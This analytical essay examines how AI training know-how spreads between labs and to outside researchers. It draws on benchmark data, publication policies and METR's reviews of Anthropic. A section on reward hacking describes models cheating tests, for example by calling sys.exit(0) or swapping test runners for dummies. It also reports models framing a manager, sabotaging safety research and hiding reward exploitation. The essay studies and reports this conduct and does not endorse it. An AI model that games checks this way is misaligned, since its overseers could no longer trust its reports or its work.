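The value of an advantage also depends on model size. In the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 in the smaller half. An advantage of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to about 12 times the compute among large models and 2.9 times among small ones. Errors in the compute estimates would also flatten the slope for large models, so the factor of 12 may be too high. Among the large models, OpenAI's lead over Meta is equivalent to about 31 times the compute. If the figures for OpenAI are even roughly right, Meta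 seems to have had a lot to learn when it began hiring from OpenAI.

### Whether compute explains the frontier

Mertens and colleagues conclude that know-how matters less at the frontier, where they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. They compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute rose almost 5,000-fold, which alone should have raised the log-odds of the score by 2.9. They rose by 2.5, as the score went from 30.2% to 84.6%. GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected for an OpenAI model with that much compute, and this shortfall cancelled the gains from shared progress and from OpenAI's advantage over Meta.

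This comparison covers about two years of progress, whereas the argument about secrecy concerns rivals at the same moment, who may have similar numbers of chips. A factor of four is small compared with 5,000, but it could determine which of two equally rich labs has the better model.

The result also depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The study's compute figures for large closed models are estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and any error in them directly affects the developer's factor. If OpenAI used ten times the estimated compute, its advantage over small developers disappears.

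As a check, Mertens and colleagues dropped the 16 models with these estimates. The best remaining late model was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%, and compute still seemed to account for most of the improvement over Llama 2. But their figure for V3's training compute, 10^25.8 operations, matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion of its parameters. V3 is a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its training took about one-eighteenth as much computation.

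On the lower figure, V3 used roughly four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, not 70 times. Four times the compute would add about 0.5 to the log-odds, but the actual rise was 1.8, so better methods and data probably explain most of DeepSeek's gain. The overcount may also explain why a company known for economical training comes last in the table.

Compute is also hard to separate from know-how because some methods help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves a tenth of the compute in a small training run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. The equation gives each developer a single advantage that is the same at every scale. If labs with huge budgets know how to make huge runs work, the equation would count much of that knowledge as an effect of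 compute. MiniMax learned from experience that a design that works in a small model can fail badly in a large one.

The effect of know-how is clearer in small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the exam fell 50-fold over the period, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to this drop. With small developers included, the drop was almost 8,000-fold, so the models that reached this modest score with the least compute came from outside the big companies. Small developers as a group were less efficient than the major ones, but the best of them also made this kind of progress.

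### What a developer effect contains

Mertens and colleagues call the developer effect "secret sauce", but it includes anything that raises the scores of all a company's models, such as good training data. An engineer who moves to a rival can describe how to filter text but can't lawfully take the text, so an advantage that comes from data may last no matter how many people leave.

Another possibility is that a company's small models learned from a larger one. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left on 94 billion tokens. The study's compute figure for Minitron matches the retraining alone and leaves out the far larger amount used to train the original. Microsoft trained some of its small Phi models on text that OpenAI's models had generated. Part of each company's 61-fold advantage therefore comes from compute that another company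 or team had already used.

A related weakness is that many of the models are variants of one another, so they aren't separate tests of what a developer knows. Of the 809 models, 770 are built on just 211 base models.

The most serious limitation for the argument about hiring is that each developer effect is one number for the whole two and a half years. Suppose one company has an advantage of 0.5 throughout, while another has an advantage of 1.0 until its secrets leak halfway through, and none afterwards. If the second company releases the same number of models in each half, both get an effect of 0.5. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to test whether developers' advantages changed over time.

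A lab can keep a permanent advantage even if all its secrets leak. Suppose one lab makes all the discoveries, and its rival gets each of them nine months later by hiring. If discoveries halve the compute needed every eight months, as the estimate cited by RAND suggests, the first lab is always 2^(9/8), or about 2.2, times as efficient as its rival, because new secrets replace the ones that leak. At that pace, an advantage of 4.3 times would mean a delay of about 17 months.

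The developer effects are therefore good evidence that know-how and other advantages take time to spread, but they don't help much in determining whether they spread in six months or never. The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because nobody knew how much compute they used while answering, so it misses the fastest convergence of the period. Differences within companies were already much larger on mathematics problems, where reasoning training later helped most, than on the general exam (186-fold compared with 41-fold).

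### Near-equal scores in 2026

For later models, the best public comparison is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its first version used nearly 40. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of one point is a little under four weeks of progress.

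In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The three companies were thus within three points, or less than three months, of one another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) names the two as the leaders of the index.

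OpenAI could not have trained a model like that in eight days, so it didn't copy Fable 5.2 after seeing it. If know-how passed between the companies, that happened months earlier. A lab can also hold back a finished model until a rival pulls ahead, which makes close releases and near ties more common.

Equal scores would be informative if the two companies had used the same amount of compute, but neither publishes how much it used. If one lab gets 4.3 times as much out of each unit of compute as another, but the other uses 4.3 times as much compute, their models will score the same even though the first lab knows a great deal that the second doesn't.

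Labs can also reach the same score in different ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining was about equally successful. GPT-4o scored 127 on Epoch's index and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A lab with weak pretraining can therefore make up for it afterwards, and a single score doesn't show whether it did.

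Scores for separate subjects show differences that an overall score does not. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall. It set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the later GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 overall but ahead in building 3D scenes and in a robotics test. These differences might come from different methods, or from the same methods applied to different training problems.

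Rates of progress give a better hint about how know-how spreads. Late in 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once on Epoch's index, by about a factor of two. OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have gained the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

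If that is right, the basic method spread much faster than the skill to exploit it. Anthropic had a reasoning model on sale 165 days after o1's announcement, and it had hired John Schulman even earlier, but it took much longer to start improving at OpenAI's pace. This would fit Lambert's view that a rival can know what to do and still take many months to do it well. The usual explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is instead that AI agents had begun to help with its research, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

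### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models shows how long the leading companies keep their advantage over developers with less money and, in China, few recruits from American labs. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed by about four months on average on Epoch's general index. On 1 September 2026 the gap was five points, which is also about four months at the recent rate of progress.

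Epoch's latest estimate, from October, covers cybersecurity, where the delay is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

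In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long each model took to reach a score that a closed model had already achieved. In his December count, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo was 177. Amazon can recruit from the leading labs far more easily than Moonshot can, so access to their former staff evidently isn't enough to close the gap.

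These delays of three to seven months combine the effects of hiring, published papers, distillation and independent discovery. They start when a company releases its model, so they exclude the time the company used it privately.

Anybody can download an open-weight model, so outside researchers can also study one a few months after the frontier reaches the same level, but they may still not know how to train one. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

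### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that bear more directly on training know-how. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the *pretraining loss* of the company's base models, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 80% gives 0.22. *Perplexity* expresses the average loss on another scale. Because the loss is measured before post-training, it separates skill in pretraining from skill in reinforcement learning, which benchmark scores combine.

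*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyses the loss of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss.

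The sudden improvement could come from more compute, better methods or AI's help with research. A simpler explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, and when it solved the problem it could apply two years of saved-up research at once.

If gw is right, OpenAI's stall counts against the claim that know-how spreads quickly through hiring. With so many researchers moving in and out, OpenAI was well placed to hire someone from any rival that knew how to avoid the problem, yet the stall lasted about two years. But perhaps no rival knew how, or OpenAI lacked the chips for larger training runs.

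Comparing the losses of OpenAI's models with those of a rival's would test know-how more directly than comparing benchmark scores. On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve beside OpenAI's, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss falls over time in both, but the values aren't directly comparable, because companies test on different text and divide it into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. To compare their know-how, both companies would have to measure loss on the same text, adjust for token length and disclose how much compute each model took.

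Pachocki acknowledged that the data show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but said the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Rivals can learn from the curve that pretraining can still improve quickly, much as they learned from o1's charts that reinforcement learning worked, but the curve does not show how to make those improvements.

Outsiders have already made a comparison of this kind for open-weight models, whose base versions they can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 reasoning models on the same recent text and adjusted for their different tokenizers. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on Epoch's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). Closed models may differ, but if they are similar, two labs could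 have identical pretraining losses and still differ in about half of the know-how that has recently improved their models.

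## Google DeepMind's publication limits and what outside researchers use instead

Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model directly, but they depend on the developer for information about how a closed model was trained. For about a decade, the big technology companies shared a lot of this information. According to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024), companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing, and universities built on the results. Google published the transformer under this arrangement in 2017. In 2022, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, ahead of Microsoft and Stanford, according to figures in Sifted. After ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake, the leading companies began asking researchers to keep their results private.

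### What DeepMind reportedly changed

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals to publish, and papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

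The limits reportedly covered more than training recipes. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions papers that DeepMind held back because they showed Google's models doing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Outside safety researchers would want to read both kinds.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI systems fail, had already described the problem under his own name. He left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult", and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his papers through, whatever the rules said. His list of papers therefore gave outsiders no sign of the problem.

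Papers that DeepMind never publishes put outside researchers further behind rival labs than a six-month embargo does, because a rival can hire the people who wrote them and a university usually can't. The embargo by itself gives rivals no head start, since the noncompetes that DeepMind reportedly imposes on some researchers last at least six months. Someone under a noncompete who leaves the day a project ends can't join a rival before the paper comes out, though gossip could still reach the rival earlier.

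### Safety research that stays inside the labs

Anthropic, by contrast, told Albergotti in 2024 that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Carlini heard much the same from its staff in more than twenty hours of conversations before he joined, though he admits he got assurances that others might not get.

Anthropic doesn't publish everything. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that two Anthropic researchers said they were largely free to publish but that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. One of them also mentioned the risk of misuse and the commercial cost.

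People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much of its safety work it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it was unpublished. He had mainly seen work on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its work on threats to humanity's survival. Steven Adler, another former employee, remembered pushback against papers that drew attention to such threats. All three could be right, since they were describing different teams and different kinds of work.

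The LessWrong post's author is confident that the leading labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why. Most of it may have innocent explanations. Busy teams don't have the weeks it takes to write a good paper, and many useful improvements seem too small or too close to earlier work to merit one. Some results ought to stay private, such as a working method for bypassing the safeguards of a model already in use. The post also suggests less innocent motives, such as wanting customers to think a lab is the only safe one, or not wanting to announce a problem it hasn't solved. A former OpenAI policy researcher had encountered the second motive, and said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

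In the post, an anonymous former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which would help labs that are close to one another. If so, an unpublished safety result reaches neighbouring labs but not universities. This is only one person's comment, and such leaks are partly good, because rival labs can use the safety techniques they hear about. But outside researchers may lose time repeating work that a lab finished a year earlier, or leave an obvious project alone because they wrongly assume a lab has done it.

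### How much the developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, checks companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

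That fall exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the team made several others stricter. Fewer companies also submitted their own reports. All 14 did in 2024, but only seven of 13 did in 2025, so the team had to search public documents for the other six, including Anthropic.

The scores for separate subjects are more useful here. The table gives the percentage of indicators that each company satisfied.

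| Company | How it gets its data | What the data contain | Compute | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 33 | 0 | 11 | 20 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Anthropic | 25 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 20 | 44 | 20 | 20 |
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Average of all 13 | 31 | 15 | 26 | 32 | 37 |

Some of these columns cover only five indicators, so a single answer moves a score by 20 points. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic clearly disclose far more about the dangers they tested for than about how they trained their models. About half the companies, including these two, name the stages of training, but only IBM releases code that others could use to train its model.

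Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM an overall score of 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the index's list. But IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, and a lab that spends billions on a model has more to lose from disclosure. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about the rest. DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights but scored only 32 and 26.

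No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score on a published test comes from memorization.

### What open models make possible

Outsiders can run many experiments on open-weight models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, for example, describes a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. The nonprofit used these problems to study when open models from Alibaba and OpenAI learn to cheat.

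For some experiments, a finished model's weights aren't enough. A researcher studying what happens when a model reads certain documents before post-training needs a copy saved at that point, but most companies release only the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI releases copies of its OLMo models from every stage of training, along with the data and training methods. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that has also released a model's weights, data and training code.

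Labs can also make substitutes for what they keep private. In early 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide that it was doing so, then had four teams try to discover what it was hiding. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released a copy of the experiment based on an open model. Outsiders can now test their own detection methods on it without any access to Claude.

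### A worked case: does learning to cheat spread?

During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes learns to pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model asked to write a program may write `sys.exit(0)`, a command that stops the program and reports success before any tests run. Developers want to know whether a model that learns such tricks only becomes a worse programmer or also starts to misbehave in other ways, which is called *emergent misalignment*.

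In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who told a model about some cheats, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. One remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

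Outsiders had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks. Three groups tried the experiment with models that anyone can download.

The first was a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which covered two OLMo models and two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. They used programming-contest problems with three built-in loopholes, so hard that a good commercial model solved only about 5% of them. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was patchy. In one test, the model works for a trading firm that will give its AI programme more money and influence if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model can fabricate a violation. The worst OLMo model from the runs with invented documents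 framed a manager 65% of the time, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a set of general questions.

Golechha and colleagues give overall scores of 2.3% to 14.8% for the cheating models they list. These figures are probably too low, because they match the sum of four test results divided by six, as if the two tests the team dropped as unsuitable for open models had each scored zero. Dividing by four gives a range of 3.5% to 22%.

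*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found even less. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on many kinds of programming tasks and left the models to discover the cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But on the six tests from Anthropic's study, both models scored about zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was evil, but this also failed.

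*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) makes it much less likely that the effect seen in these two results depended on something peculiar to Anthropic. In September, Jose and Stastny reported on training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on just 103 programming problems. The problems' tests were wrong, so an honest solution could not pass, and the instructions described the cheats. Runs that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned, with scores from 0.25 to 0.36 on an average of ten measures. Inoculation prompting lowered the score to about the level of runs that never learned to cheat.

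| Team | Models | Training tasks | How the model learned about cheats | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Its own production tasks | Instructions or documents | Strong and consistent |
| AI Security Institute | OLMo, GPT-OSS | Contest problems, three cheats | Instructions, documents or both | Patchy |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | Varied tasks, many cheats | By itself | Almost none |
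| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | 103 problems with wrong tests | Instructions, with or without documents | Clear |

The teams' scores can't be compared directly. Golechha and colleagues replaced Anthropic's graders with a stricter one, because the originals counted a small model's confused or garbled answers as sinister. Jose and Stastny averaged a different set of tests.

The models also differ, but that can't fully explain the near-zero result, since Yudelson and Ivanov showed that both of their models become broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of insecure code. They suspect that telling a model about the cheats in advance matters, perhaps because it teaches the model to see "reward hacking" as a single bad trait, whereas their own models just learned a collection of tricks.

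### What access would have changed

Golechha and colleagues write that not knowing Anthropic's training methods was "a blocker" for their further work. They wanted to study how cheating leads to other misbehaviour, which required a model that showed the effect reliably. Theirs didn't, and they listed possible reasons: Claude may be larger, it may have learned from its training data to think of cheating as wicked, or Anthropic's training may have given it a firmer sense of its own character. Anthropic knows which of these are true of Claude. The team did get some early advice from MacDiarmid and a colleague, but a few pages of detail about the training might have saved them months.

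The researchers also lacked the computing power to easily train models with more than 500 billion parameters. If Claude is that large, even a full description of Anthropic's methods would not have let them repeat the study at a similar scale.

Work done without access still produced findings that weren't in Anthropic's study. Golechha and colleagues noticed that when they penalised a model more strongly for drifting from its starting point, it was more likely to write an honest-looking attempt at the problem and then cheat anyway. They tested this in only a few runs, but if it holds up in larger models, it is bad news for developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning.

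Jose and Stastny's main result was also new. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a harmless way to help developers find flaws. The model seemed to accept this and defended it in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. A developer who checked only the model's stated beliefs would have thought the documents had worked.

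Because OLMo is open, the institute's team could insert its documents before post-training, as Anthropic had. With GPT-OSS, the team had to start from OpenAI's finished models, and neither learned to use the cheats when the documents were the only source of information about them. Starting from finished models may not be the reason, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test with an earlier copy.

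### Which safety questions need the secrets

Outside researchers can't use Llama to find out whether Anthropic's current training is making the next Claude dishonest. They would need the training tasks, the records of the run and the model itself, or they would have to rely on people whom Anthropic lets in by agreement. They would need the same kind of access at Google or OpenAI to find out whether inoculation prompting works in production there. These are probably the most urgent questions about any particular model, and safety research on them does depend on training secrets.

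Researchers need only a model they are able to train to test whether cheating *can* spread into other misbehaviour, or whether a belief implanted by documents is deeply held. Experiments that intervene partway through training need a documented model like OLMo. All of these rely to some extent on training know-how, but it can be already public. Jose and Stastny trained Llama with GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek had published, and Golechha and colleagues used a later variant. If every developer had kept such algorithms secret, the outside teams would have had to invent one first.

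Other safety work requires neither trade secrets nor access to a model. Wan and colleagues scored Anthropic from public documents, and RAND developed its security levels by questioning experts.

The argument depends on how outsiders' projects divide among these groups, but nobody seems to have counted. In the invented example from the beginning, the argument holds only if over three-eighths of all safety research has to wait for the secret method. The cheating experiments suggest that the share is lower, since three outside teams made progress on a question that came from inside a frontier lab. But the teams knew to ask it because Anthropic had published its result. If Anthropic had kept the finding to itself, they might have worked on something else that year.

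## METR's reviews of Anthropic: outsiders admitted by agreement

A lab can show its private records to outsiders under contract, without anyone changing employers. Anthropic has done this with Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which published its conclusions in autumn 2026. METR had to leave out much of what it learned, because anything it published for university researchers would also be available to Anthropic's rivals.

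METR has taken no funding from AI companies and turns down donations from frontier developers' employees, though it uses a lot of free tokens. It also needs a company's permission to review it, which could tempt it to be lenient. It has shown little sign of leniency so far. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no".

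### The October review

On 20 October METR published a fairly brief review of whether Anthropic's models might do serious harm by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single document, the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August. Anthropic could have deleted any part of the review or stopped METR from publishing it, but did neither. Its comments did not change METR's conclusions.

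Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They also thought less of one of Anthropic's safeguards after reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one. An equally expert reader of the public version would probably have rated that safeguard higher. This is direct evidence that some safety work depends on a lab's private information, although in this case the information was about safety, not how to train a stronger model.

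### The November assessment

METR examined Anthropic's training in much more depth for its second project, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews with staff.

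*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw. Anthropic provided measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute it used for each kind of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. A rival could learn a lot from these about what was working at Anthropic, even without the code. But Anthropic could decline any request, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

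Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the speed-up. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it.

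If progress really has doubled in speed, any delay in learning a secret leaves rivals and outsiders further behind. In the invented example, the rival's nine-month wait would now cover as much progress as 18 months did at the old pace, and the outsiders' 24-month wait would cover as much as four years did. A recruit's knowledge would also go out of date sooner, so hiring would be a less effective way to catch up.

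### What Anthropic removed

The contract let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it let METR state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could hardly describe some of the redacted material without revealing the confidential information.

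Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might hold back further acceleration. Readers therefore know that METR found no obvious bottleneck, but not why it reached that conclusion. They might have disagreed if they had seen the data, because much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to put it together. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

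The two versions of Anthropic's August report differed on a point that matters for safety. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

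The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed this early-warning threshold. METR published both documents on 5 November. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it apparently already had. Outsiders could not have told from the August report how close the company was.

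Even most of METR's staff don't know what Anthropic redacted from the report. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know the details of an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. The arrangement therefore resembles one of RAND's compartments with a few outsiders in it. Those outsiders can warn the public, but they can't publish the data for other researchers to build on.

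### Six evaluators with staff-like access

While METR was finishing this work, Anthropic gave it more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of employees. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and office space and can see nearly as much as its own risk assessors. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

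Anthropic says it doesn't publish the information because malicious people could use some of it and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does and to share their evidence and reasoning with everyone else. Under this arrangement, METR may learn a great deal about how Anthropic trains Claude, but a professor who wants to reproduce one of Anthropic's methods doesn't get the information.

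Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and each organisation it admits could leak its secrets. An evaluator that works with several frontier labs is an attractive target, since a thief could get several companies' secrets at once. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 somebody stole a key it used to access public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

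### Whether the secrets had already leaked

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. That concern is worth taking seriously, because if METR's evidence explains how Anthropic doubled its pace, publishing it could help every other developer do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid this and had called in September for the industry to slow down, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

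The reason makes sense only if other labs don't already know these things. Anthropic evidently believes that some of its secrets haven't reached its rivals, which counts against the premise that hiring spreads them quickly. Anthropic can judge this fairly well, because it has hired many people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and can see what surprises them.

This is limited evidence, for several reasons. An unnecessary redaction does Anthropic little harm, because readers are the ones who lose the evidence, so the company might remove material that it only suspects is still secret. It also had an obvious commercial motive to redact. And Anthropic may leak less than other labs, because far more researchers join it than leave, so its secrets could be safe even if OpenAI's are not.

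Some of the data was also very new, because METR's work ended a week before it published, so even a method that would leak within nine months would still have been secret. In the invented example, publishing a method after two months would give it to the rival seven months sooner than hiring would, while publishing after nine months would give the rival no advantage. Anthropic's reason is therefore compatible with fairly fast leaks, as long as they take months and not weeks.

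The reason for redacting evidence weakens as the evidence gets older. Some of what METR examined concerned the acceleration of late 2025, and if know-how passes between labs in nine months, rivals had probably learned the main points by November 2026. Redacting them then would only have kept them from universities and nonprofits. Redactions that expired after a year would still protect a secret from rivals while it was new, but would keep it from outsiders for a year instead of indefinitely.

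People at different labs seem to learn less from one another than the hiring argument implies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is very difficult, socially and legally, so companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. Researchers at AI companies often tell Cotra that they study rivals' papers and risk reports for practical help with problems such as alignment training, but these rarely contain enough detail. They would not need to search the risk reports if recruits brought all the details with them. However, Cotra is mainly describing safety work, and a researcher who had learned a rival's secret from a new colleague would be unlikely to mention it to an evaluator.

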